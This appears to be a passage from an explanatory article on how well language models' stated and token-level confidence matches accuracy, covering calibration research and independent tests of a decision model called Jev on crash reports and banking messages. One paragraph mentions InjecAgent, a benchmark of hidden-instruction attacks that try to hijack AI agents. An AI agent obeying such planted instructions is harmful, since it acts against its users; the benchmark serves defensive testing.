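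For chat models, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate the correctness of one sampled answer from the model's *expected accuracy* on the question, which is the share of right answers over unlimited attempts. Matching confidence to expected accuracy is what they call *capability calibration*. In the Australian example the expected accuracy is 0.7, while any single answer is simply right or wrong. If μ is the expected accuracy and *s* the stated confidence, the average squared error against single answers splits into two parts:

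average (s − right or wrong)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

With s = 0.7 and μ = 0.7, the first part is zero and the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Even a confidence that perfectly describes the model's ability would get a Brier score of 0.21 on this question, purely because the model's answers vary.

Yang and colleagues estimated expected accuracy by sampling 100 answers per question from three open models on seven datasets of factual, mathematical and exam questions. A single answer's correctness poorly predicted the question's expected accuracy. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, questions that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got wrong in a single attempt had expected accuracies across the whole range from 0 to 1, as did questions it got right.

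One of their methods asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and used the option probability of "Yes" against "No" as its confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the squared error was 0.042 for Olmo, 0.607 for Qwen3-8B and 0.615 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Picking confidence values at random would have scored about 0.3 for all three, so the estimates were excellent for Olmo but worse than random for the other two.

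Training a small classifier on a model's internal activations worked better, but only on data like its training data. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier trained on TriviaQA had an error of 0.108 on that dataset and 0.318 on school mathematics, about the same as the 0.314 that random values would have scored. As with the two help desks, the correct mapping from signal to probability differed between the two datasets.

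The distinction matters when a program can retry. If a coding tool's model solves a task in 70% of attempts, the probability that at least one of three independent attempts works is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, so retrying helps if the tool can recognize a working solution. Asking Jev about the same ticket three times does not bring this improvement.

How often a model gives an answer can still match how often that answer is true. Base models, which have not yet had chat training, were already known to have calibrated next-token probabilities. Those probabilities are about which words follow in text, and text contains many false statements. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, reports that base models were also remarkably well calibrated when their answers were sampled and assessed for meaning. The finding covers particular models and questions, and the two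 frequencies are still different quantities.

### The die and the coin

Random devices make a convenient test because the true chance of each outcome is known. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024) gave language models a text describing a random event, such as the throw of a fair die, and compared their next-token probabilities for the outcome with the true, uniform distribution.

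People soon tried the same with Jev. Molas links to posts on X in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) has "83% Confidence, 19% Accuracy!" in its headline. Those figures match a fair-die test whose details are second-hand and unconfirmed. In 400 trials, Jev reportedly chose face 1 every time, with a mean stated probability of 82.9%, and was right in 19.0% of them.

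If the details are accurate, the 19.0% accuracy is consistent with luck. It corresponds to 76 correct predictions in 400 rolls, and a fair die would show any given face about 67 times, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. The model chose face 1 in 100% of its answers, which isn't a mistake, because no face is more likely than another. The mistake is that it assigned face 1 a probability of 82.9%, when the true chance was one in six, or 16.7%.

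The test shows that Jev's option probability can be far from a chance that follows directly from the question, but not why. Face 1 may have won because it came first in the list, which a repeat with shuffled options could check. If the question was the same in all 400 trials, they measure the die 400 times but Jev on only one input. The trials can't be used to estimate how often Jev sends tickets to the wrong team.

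A support message usually contains clues about which team should handle it, whereas the description of a fair die contains none about the next roll. Many business questions fall in between. Whether a customer will cancel next month or dispute a payment depends partly on future events that can't be known from the text of the request. There is more reason to doubt a high option probability on such a question than the same number on a routing question.

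## What does a language model's written confidence measure?

Developers often get written confidence from a chat model by adding a "confidence" field to the JSON schema that the reply must follow, next to the field for the team. The schema ensures that the reply includes a number and can restrict it to values between 0 and 1, but doesn't specify how to calculate it. The model writes the number token by token, like the rest of the reply.

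### From digits to a number

Suppose the help desk sends the Stripe ticket to a chat model, which has written "technical" and then "0." in the confidence field. The next token has a probability of, say, 0.70 of being 9, 0.25 of being 8 and 0.05 of being 7. If the software always takes the most probable token, the field will contain 0.9. If it samples, the same ticket will get 0.9 in 70% of attempts and 0.8 in 25%, even if the model writes "technical" every time.

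The order of the fields matters too. A model generates text from left to right, so if "confidence" comes before "team" in the schema, the number refers to an answer that the model hasn't written yet.

A developer can also get a number by asking the model to judge a finished answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and researchers call the result P(True). As Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, describe it, the prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and offers "(a) Yes" and "(b) No". The program then reads the probabilities of the two replies:

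P(True) = P(a) / [P(a) + P(b)]

If "(a)" has a probability of 0.75 and "(b)" has 0.15, P(True) is 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens and is left out of the calculation. P(True) is therefore an option probability for a question about the answer rather than the ticket.

One ticket can now have four numbers (the values are invented):

| Number | Where it comes from | Value |
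|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | The tokens of "technical" | 0.98 |
| Written confidence | The digits in the confidence field | 0.90 |
| Token probability of the written figure | The digit 9 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | "Yes" against "No" in a follow-up question | 0.83 |

No formula connects the written 0.90 to the other three, so only experiments can show what it measures.

### A few favorite values

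When language models state their confidence, they use some numbers far more often than others. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to classify the sentences in SST-2, a dataset of film-review excerpts, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values, and more than half of its answers gave a confidence of exactly 95. Across four classification datasets, the five most common values made up an average of 92% of the answers. Answers also clustered with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when the scale was shortened to 0 to 9.

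This limits the thresholds a developer can choose. On SST-2, one threshold held back 23.6% of the answers and left an accuracy of 97.9% among the rest. A developer who needed 98% had to move to the next value, which held back 39.7%. That is 140 more answers for a person to check, out of fewer than 900, to gain the last tenth of a percentage point. (The stricter threshold overshot the target, at 98.7%.)

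Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities of the digits that the model could have written as well as the digits it did write:

confidence = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*), with *d* running from 0 to 9

Two answers with a written confidence of 95 can have different weighted confidences. In one example, the first answer's tens digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and its units digit was 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Its weighted confidence is 63 + 24 + 4 = 91. For the second answer, the probabilities of the same digits were 0.99 and 0.01 for the tens and 0.9 and 0.1 for the units, which gives 94.4. A threshold between 91 and 94.4 would separate the two answers. The calculation is approximate because the units probabilities apply only after the tens digit that the model wrote, and an API normally doesn't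 return the probabilities for the digit that would have followed an 8.

On SST-2, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy required withholding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Random confidence values had a lower ECE than either, at 0.223, although their AUROC of 0.482 was no better than chance.

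Clustering can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers held back and measure the area under the curve. If a method produces only a few distinct confidence values, a straight line between two points gives it credit for results at thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods, one of which sampled four answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence. This method ranked first with straight lines and last with steps, which are the correct way to draw the curve.

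### Where the figure comes from

A language model may produce its written confidence by restating its token probabilities in words. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and a request for a confidence level that ended in a colon. The model might work out its confidence only at the colon, just before writing it, or it might form an estimate right after the answer, store it and retrieve it later.

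The experiments supported the second account. The researchers took the difference between the network's activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it to the activations in new cases, a technique called *activation steering*. Steering at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

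They also copied activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence cases caused no such drop.

In a third test, the researchers blocked information from passing directly from particular earlier tokens to the colon. Blocking the line break changed the first token of the confidence figure in up to about 21% of cases. Blocking the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control test. This pattern appeared only with a short prompt. With the original prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information also reached the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between.

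Written confidence contains information that the answer's token probabilities lack. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10.0% of the variance in written confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%.

That extra information isn't necessarily about whether the answer is right, because the percentages describe how well each source predicts the written figure. The average token logprob separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the written figure did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A second paper by the lead author suggests that much of it concerns something else.

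### Correctness or commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses separate AUROCs to measure how well the same confidence ratings predict whether a model later commits to its answer and whether that answer is correct. In the first phase, the model answered a question and rated its confidence in the answer without being told about the second phase. In the second phase, it saw its answer again and had to either commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or abstain by replying "I don't know".

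The experiment tested eight models on four sets of questions. Four of the models wrote out their reasoning first. Across the 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. The average difference was indistinguishable from zero for the token probabilities of the answer options, which Kumaran had recalibrated on separate questions.

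A gap like this could arise even if written confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its confidence was below 60, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It would predict correctness less well, because some answers at 70 would be wrong and some at 50 would be right.

To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of written confidence that the token probabilities could predict and tested what was left. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance level. In the reverse test, the part of the token probability that written confidence could not predict still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

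This argument depends on using token probabilities to represent the model's evidence about correctness. That is reasonable for the four models without written reasoning, where token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and confidence ratings in words had 0.53 to 0.65. It is less reasonable for the reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text and the probability of the final answer token captures only a little of it. Kumaran could compare the two signals in seven reasoning-model combinations, and in four of them written confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But in 15 of the 16 reasoning-model combinations, written confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

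Activations inside Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the activations immediately after the answer, the same position that mattered in the earlier study. The classifiers predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

A high written confidence is still some evidence that the answer is right, because every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But for the Stripe ticket, a written 0.9 is better evidence that the model would stick with "technical" if allowed to withdraw it than that the technical team can solve the problem.

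### Which signal is better?

Earlier comparisons of written confidence and token probabilities disagreed. Tian and colleagues (2023) found written confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the text that comes before the answer when the researcher reads its token probability, which can change the result.

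One study prompted five open models for a short answer and the probability that it was correct, on four question-answering datasets. For each of the 20 model-dataset combinations, the researchers kept the answers, written probabilities and correctness labels fixed and measured the token probability of the same answer in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

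Token probability also ranked the answers better after the full prompt, with an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.568 after the bare question. Written confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher would therefore usually conclude that written confidence ranks answers better if they used the bare question, but that token probability does if they used the full prompt. The choice of context changed the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of the difference itself (0.304). Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction.

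The comparison was much steadier when the models chose from listed options, as they would when routing a ticket. In these cases, the difference in AUROC changed by 0.043 on average, and the ranking of the two signals never reversed. Kim and Kang mostly tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a few with up to 72 billion. They did not test closed models or have models reason before answering.

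The models also rated ready-made answers. On average, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer scored higher in only about a third of the pairs, the wrong answer scored higher in 22%, and the two tied in 46%. Switching between two accepted forms of a correct answer changed the confidence by 0.114, about twice the average gap between correct and wrong answers. The models did give low confidence, 0.183 on average, to answers taken from unrelated questions. A check based on written confidence might therefore catch a ticket sent to an absurd team but miss one sent to billing instead of technical.

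Written confidence is still useful in practice because it works with any chat model, whereas many services don't return token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues name OpenAI among those providers, but Kumaran obtained token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so access depends on the model. Written confidence can also be more accurate. In the four classification datasets, Qwen3-32B's written confidence had a lower ECE (0.235 against 0.283) and a higher AUROC (0.661 against 0.623) than the token probability of its label.

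Pal and colleagues report a wider difference, with an average ECE of 0.127 for written confidence and 0.428 for probabilities read from true/false tokens, mostly with methods like P(True). But the averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of tasks.

Training can make written confidence more useful, at least for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) started with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the entropy of the first answer token. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the model to state a confidence that matched how many were right.

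The first attempt, which was preregistered, failed. It left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence and didn't teach the model to write anything else. A second attempt, outside the registered plan, included those questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. The trained model wrote almost only two values, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% at 95%, and its overall accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. A developer would therefore get a better warning signal, but the model would be less accurate and its 95% still couldn't be read as a probability.

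### Do models act on their confidence?

If written confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit, the model should act in line with it. One study finds that confidence does guide behavior, but another finds models acting against it.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. The lower the probability it had given its chosen option in the first round, the more likely it was to abstain in the second. Written confidence improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even though it predicted correctness less well than the token probabilities did.

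The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3 27B, which normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering its activations toward low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and steering them toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Steering worked mostly by shifting probability between the abstain option and the real answers, and less by changing the confidence threshold for answering.

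Pal and colleagues tested seven models in other situations. In one experiment, the models estimated the probability of future events, such as an AI company reaching a certain revenue. In a separate conversation, they saw a market's probability for the same event and had to place a bet. A model that estimated 40% should bet on "yes" if the market's probability is 25%. No model bet on the side implied by its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often did so less than half the time. The models probably knew how to bet, since six of the seven always chose the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin.

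In another experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate. For Mistral Small, written confidence was almost unrelated to searching.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence influences whether a model abstains, but it need not determine each action. In GPT-4o, confidence alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in abstaining, by a common statistical measure. Pal and colleagues also found a mostly positive but loose relationship in the search experiment, which is the closest to abstaining.

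The betting results are harder to reconcile, but the model may not have held the same belief in both conversations. The betting prompt showed it the market's probability and told it to form its own estimate before betting. A model that formed a new estimate could bet consistently with it and still contradict its earlier figure. Pal and colleagues accept that their confidence measures may be partly responsible, and consider unstable model behavior another likely cause.

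The choice of models and prompts also favors the positive finding. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma mostly ignored the standard instruction to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. The results show that models can use confidence to decide whether to answer, but not that a given model will do so with a given prompt.

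Given the standard instruction to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage confident, GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, but it didn't follow the percentage literally. When its recalibrated token probability was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a required level of only about 46%. A coding tool whose prompt says "ask the user if you are less than 80% confident" therefore has no reliable 80% threshold, even if it usually asks more often when the model is unsure.

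## How well have decision models' probabilities matched outcomes?

In the launch post *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), TypeSafe's founder writes that every answer from Jev comes with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores", and explains calibration as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". That describes discrimination rather than calibration. A model that was right 60% of the time when it stated 0.9, and 40% of the time when it stated 0.7, would fit the description, although both stated probabilities are 30 percentage points too high.

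### A larger model as the yardstick

TypeSafe judged the probabilities by comparing them with reference probabilities from other models. Islam quotes the launch post as describing these as the "largest, smartest, and most expensive external models". She points out that this measures agreement with bigger models, and that the post contains no calibration metrics.

The method has practical advantages over human labeling. A large model supplies a probability for every case within seconds, while human labels cost money and record only whether an answer was right or wrong.

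Suppose a large model gives "technical" a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 tickets, and 80 of them turn out to be technical. A small model that also returns 0.95 agrees perfectly with the large model but is 15 points too high. Another small model that returns 0.80 matches the outcomes but differs from the large model by 15 points. Ranking the small models by their agreement with the large model would put the badly calibrated one first.

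The result therefore depends on how well the larger models are calibrated. Superhuman's *Soft Labels, Hard Wins* describes using frontier models to produce training labels for the company's own text classifiers. About 99% of the models' raw predictions were above 0.95 or below 0.05. Superhuman calls the models overconfident, which may be true, but extreme predictions are overconfident only if they are wrong more often than their probabilities imply, and checking that requires labels from another source.

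### Texas crash reports

The most thorough independent test is *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), in which two transport researchers at Texas State University used Jev to read police accounts of road crashes in Texas. An officer fills in a form and also writes a short account, which often mentions details the form has no box for, such as a driver's pregnancy. The researchers asked Jev 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts. Sixteen were yes/no questions, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep or a tire blowout had contributed to the crash.

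Three trained coders then answered some of the yes/no questions for 400 of the accounts. They used the same definitions as Jev, without seeing its probabilities, and labeled what the account stated, even if they suspected something else had happened. At least two coders judged each of 2,465 account-question pairs. Dropping the 49 pairs the coders disagreed on or found unclear left 2,416 labels. Rafe and Das had picked extra cases from the uncertain middle of Jev's probability range, where there are few, and weighted the results to represent the accounts as a whole.

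With every probability above 0.5 counted as a yes, 90.2% of Jev's yeses were right (its precision), and it found 91.5% of the cases where yes was the correct answer (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.908. Performance varied widely between questions. Jev was perfect on pregnancy in this sample, but only 29% of its yeses were right when the question was whether somebody was not wearing a seat belt.

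Jev's probabilities were too high overall. Its average probability of yes was 4.8%, while the true share was 2.7% according to the labels. A safety office that added up the probabilities to estimate how many crashes involved these factors would overcount by about 80%.

Rafe and Das also fitted a curve that relates the stated probability *p* to the observed share of yes. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

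log-odds of the observed share = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *p*

With perfect calibration, *a* is 0 and *b*, the *calibration slope*, is 1. For Jev, *a* was −0.82 and *b* was 1.63.

| Jev's probability of yes | Share of yes on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |

A slope above 1 means the stated probabilities are not extreme enough. When Jev gave 0.10, yes was almost never right, and when it gave 0.90, yes was right more than 90% of the time. The negative *a* lowers the curve, so stated probabilities are too high below about 0.79 and too low above it.

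The expected calibration error was very low (0.0231), probably in large part because the questions were easy. Most accounts don't mention most of the factors, so nearly every answer is a clear "no" with a probability near zero.

Recalibration on the same labels cut the ECE by a factor of 3.3, to 0.0069. Rafe and Das fitted the correction on half of the accounts and measured the error on the other half, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Separate corrections for each question reduced the error on 10 of the 11 questions with enough labels and raised it slightly on the other, vehicle defects.

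The choice of labels greatly affected how accurate Jev appeared. For drug involvement, its agreement with the coders was 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but its agreement with the boxes ticked on the police form was only 0.48. Rafe and Das attribute such gaps mainly to officers who describe something in the account but leave it off the form. When Jev found a factor that was missing from the form, the coders confirmed it 59% of the time. For most questions, though, the calibration error was about the same against either set of labels.

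### A chat model with better numbers

The researchers gave the labeled cases to two chat models as well and asked each to state a probability.

| Model | F1 | Calibration slope | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 1.63 | 0.0231 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 2.55 | 0.0282 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.98 | 0.0027 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's written confidence was far better calibrated than the probabilities that TypeSafe had trained Jev to produce. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate of the three but had the highest calibration error. The two chat models had the advantage of reasoning before answering and seeing 20 accounts at a time. Running chat models at this scale would also be expensive, at a list price of $7.95 per thousand accounts for a mid-priced model, compared with $0.154 for Jev. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a model's probabilities are trustworthy just because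 it is a decision model. Rafe and Das conclude that calibration has to be checked for each model.

This result also affects how to interpret TypeSafe's agreement scores. Two large models from leading companies read the same accounts here, and only one was well calibrated. A small model could score well or badly on agreement depending on which of them supplied the reference.

### Steps of 0.01

Jev's yes/no probabilities in the crash test came in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00. In 2.4 million answers, zero never occurred and one occurred twice. Rafe and Das found nothing about this in TypeSafe's documentation. (The quickstart example with the Stripe ticket has a yes/no probability of 0.999, which isn't one of these steps, so the precision may depend on the version.)

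The steps make calibration impossible for rare events. If every answer is at least 0.01, the average is at least 0.01 too. But the average of calibrated probabilities equals the true share of yes. When that share is below 1%, the two can't be equal, however well the model separates yes from no. With δ for the smallest probability the model can return and ρ for the true share, and no zeros,

ECE ≥ δ − ρ

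According to the police forms, 0.43% of the crashes involved phone use. If that is the true share, the ECE for this question is at least 0.01 − 0.0043 = 0.0057. Three more of the 16 questions ask about factors recorded on the forms in less than 1% of crashes: drug involvement, driving the wrong way and medical episodes.

The effect is clearest for the pregnancy question. In a random sample of 150,000 accounts, Jev's probabilities added up to about 1,770 cases, but only about 174 accounts had a probability above 0.5. Four fifths of the total came from accounts at the minimum probability of 0.01, most of which presumably had nothing to do with pregnancy.

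If a payments company asked Jev about a million harmless transactions and got a fraud probability of 0.01 for each, it would budget for 10,000 frauds. This error wouldn't affect a program that acts only on probabilities above 0.8, but it would distort sums and averages, which are a main reason for wanting calibrated probabilities. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that calibration makes a model reliable for estimating average losses but doesn't make it useful for individual decisions.

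### 1,232 banking messages

On 30 September 2026, Islam, a data engineer at the software firm Verne, ran Jev on 1,232 customer messages from Banking77, a public dataset with 77 types of request, called intents. Jev can return probabilities of exactly zero in choice questions, which matters in this test.

Jev chose the right intent for 79.5% of the messages, but its mean stated confidence was 88.1%, or 8.6 points higher. Its ECE was also 8.6 points (0.086). Overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another when the ECE is calculated, so the two figures match only if Jev was overconfident or accurate in practically every bin.

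The error was much larger for answers with a confidence below 1.0. About 41% of the answers had a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of these were right. For the other 59%, Islam's figures imply a mean confidence of about 80% and an accuracy of about 67%. Only 44% of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right.

Islam concludes that confidence was reliable at the top of the scale but not in the middle. That seems fair for routing messages, but confidence at the top was still slightly too high. Of roughly 505 answers with a confidence of 1.0, about 13 were wrong. If 1.0 is rounded from a value of at least 0.995, we would expect at most two or three errors.

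Jev gave the right intent a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of the messages, or about 76. It doesn't choose options with zero probability, so it got all of these messages wrong, and they make up about 30% of its errors in the test. A program can't correct these errors by falling back on Jev's second choice.

The zeros may come from rounding. If choice probabilities also come in steps of 0.01, an option shown as zero could have had a probability of up to 0.005. One such option should be right less than once in 200 times, but a list of 77 intents can contain more than 70 of them, and together they could hold several percent of the probability. So the zeros don't prove that Jev gave the right answer no probability. The effect for a developer is the same, because the software receives only the rounded number, and a correction that rescales the probabilities leaves a zero at zero.

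Islam then tried a correction with a single adjustable number, the *temperature*, which flattens or sharpens every distribution. She fitted it on some of the messages, measured the error on others, and took the median of 50 such splits. Without the correction, the ECE was 0.092. Fitting the temperature on 50 labeled messages brought it down to 0.059, and 400 labels brought it to 0.058. The extra 350 labels gained almost nothing because one number doesn't need much data, and one number can't repair errors that differ along the scale. (Some of the remaining 0.058 is probably sampling noise, which keeps a measured ECE above zero even for a perfect model.)

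### Confidence field or top probability?

Islam doesn't make clear whether her figures refer to the confidence field or to the probability of the chosen intent. Her temperature correction suggests she used the probability, since a temperature acts on the option probabilities. If so, the 44% is a calibration failure, because Jev gave its choice a probability of about 0.65 and the choice was right much less often.

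If she used the confidence field instead, the size of Jev's overconfidence depends on the field's formula. The best guess from the Stripe example is the rescaled sum of squares. With that formula, a value of 0.65 corresponds to a top probability of about 0.78 when two intents share all the probability. Jev would then have been more overconfident than it appears, because its top probability would have been about 78% while it was right 44% of the time. This formula never gives a value above the top probability, so the average gap of 8.6 points would also be an underestimate.

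The entropy formula could reverse the conclusion. On a list of 77 options, a top probability of 0.5 with five other options at 0.1 each gives a confidence of 0.66. If most answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were like this, Jev gave its choices a probability of around 50% and was right 44% of the time, which is a small error.

### Overconfident here, underconfident there

Islam describes the crash result as the opposite of the problem she found, because a slope of 1.63 indicates underconfidence. Both tests used version 1.13 of Jev, so a change of model probably doesn't explain the difference.

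The two results contradict each other less when they are put on the same scale. On the curve that Rafe and Das fitted, a yes at 0.65 is right about 55% of the time, which is overconfident, and Islam found 44% in the same range. The underconfidence is in yeses above about 0.79 and in noes. When Jev gave "yes" a probability of 0.35, and so "no" 0.65, "no" was right about 86% of the time. Noes make up most of the crash data because the factors are rare, whereas Islam's test has no such default answer.

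Another cause is the one that separated the two help desks earlier, namely how common each answer is. Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect in terms of odds:

odds after reading the message = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence

Suppose a message's wording is nine times as likely in a technical ticket as in any other. At a help desk where half the tickets are technical, that wording raises the odds that the ticket is technical from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. At a desk where a tenth of the tickets are technical, it raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. A model that returns 0.8 for this message at both desks is underconfident at the first and overconfident at the second.

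Difficulty is probably part of the reason too. Banking77 has many intents that differ only in detail, while the crash questions came with written definitions of what counts as a yes, which covered borderline cases. If training fitted the spread of Jev's probabilities to questions of average difficulty, those probabilities would be too extreme on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones.

The handling of labels also widens the gap between the studies' results. Rafe and Das left out the cases that their coders couldn't settle. These are likely to be hard for Jev too, so excluding them makes Jev look more accurate and therefore more underconfident. Treating all 49 excluded cases as errors would lower the F1 from 0.908 to 0.875. Islam used the dataset's labels as they stood, so any wrong label counts as a mistake by Jev and makes it look more overconfident.

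Molas, whom Islam quotes, concludes that Jev's outputs are "good scores" for ranking examples but shouldn't be read as good probabilities. This is sound advice for a developer with no labels, though it slightly overrates the scores on the crash questions about seat belts and wrong-way driving, where they produce many false alarms. Both tests show that a developer with 50 or more labels doesn't have to give up on the probabilities.

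### Accuracy, stability and small gates

Other tests measure calibration less directly. The engineer's experiment that Tech Trenches describes used 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attempts to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. About 454 answers (41.1%) had a derived certainty of 0.90 or more, and all of them were right. If the cases are independent, the true error rate for such answers could still be as high as about 0.7%. This is good evidence that the 0.90 threshold is reliable on that benchmark, but it doesn't show how often answers with a certainty of 0.70 were right.

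Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* compares Jev with two open-weight decision models, Decider-2B and Laya, and with general models. Snowflake has an interest in the subject because it sells a decision service. Accuracy depended strongly on the options. Laya matched the reference label for 95.3% of banking messages when the intents were broad, and for 81.7% when they were closely related payment requests. Reversing or shuffling the list of intents changed four of Laya's 60 answers on the closely related requests and none of Jev's. This is evidence against Jev simply favoring whichever option comes first, although its probabilities may have changed without affecting its answers.

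Jev is often less accurate than larger models. Islam cites a text annotation study by Ibrahim and Zaki in which a commercial decision model trailed the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, at a median cost 44 times lower. Jevals, which publicly compares Jev with six language models, reports that Jev costs $0.029 to $0.043 per thousand decisions, so a developer can afford to test it on thousands of local cases. Islam's whole run cost less than ten cents. Labeling the cases costs more, and for the crash test it took about 3.4 hours per coder, according to Rafe and Das.

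None of these figures can be applied to another maker's service. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the crash test, but OpenAI's Decisions API runs on a different model, GPT-6 Luna, and Rafe and Das tested probabilities that the chat model wrote on request.

### What the labels recorded

All of these tests compare an answer with somebody's reading of a text. In Banking77, the label is the message's intent. A bank using that label to route the message would also need to know whether the team that received it could solve the customer's problem, but the dataset contains only the message and the label. The crash labels record what the officer wrote, so if the officer wrongly blamed a phone, a yes from Jev still counts as correct.

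Rafe and Das come closest to measuring the consequences of acting. They added Jev's recalibrated probabilities to the factors recorded on police forms and estimated how many injury and fatal crashes in Texas each factor would then account for. The total across nine factors rose by 10,747 a year, from 28,057. Phone use rose from 732 crashes a year to about 2,066, and the coders had confirmed 90% of Jev's extra findings on that question. A safety office might reasonably start a campaign against phone use based on these numbers. It would need new crash data to find out whether the campaign prevented any crashes, because that would depend on much that police reports don't record.

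## Why can a probable answer lead to a wrong action?

An online shop might use a decision model to read customers' messages. When the model finds a refund request, the shop's software automatically pays the customer $80. Even if the model identifies the request correctly, the payment may be wrong because the customer isn't entitled to a refund or is owed a different amount.

### Two meanings of a correct action

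An action is correct by a *reviewer's standard* if a person who knew every relevant fact available at the time would have done the same. It is correct by an *outcome standard* if it turns out better than the alternatives, including asking a person.

An action can be correct by the reviewer's standard even when another action would be better by the outcome standard. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a jacket that never arrived. The courier has recorded the parcel as lost, and the shop refunds lost parcels, so the software pays $80. Two days later the parcel turns up, and the customer keeps both the jacket and the money. The payment was correct by the reviewer's standard, because a fully informed reviewer would also have paid. But if the software had put the request in a three-day queue for a person to review, the jacket would have arrived before anybody paid, so asking a person was the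 better action by the outcome standard.

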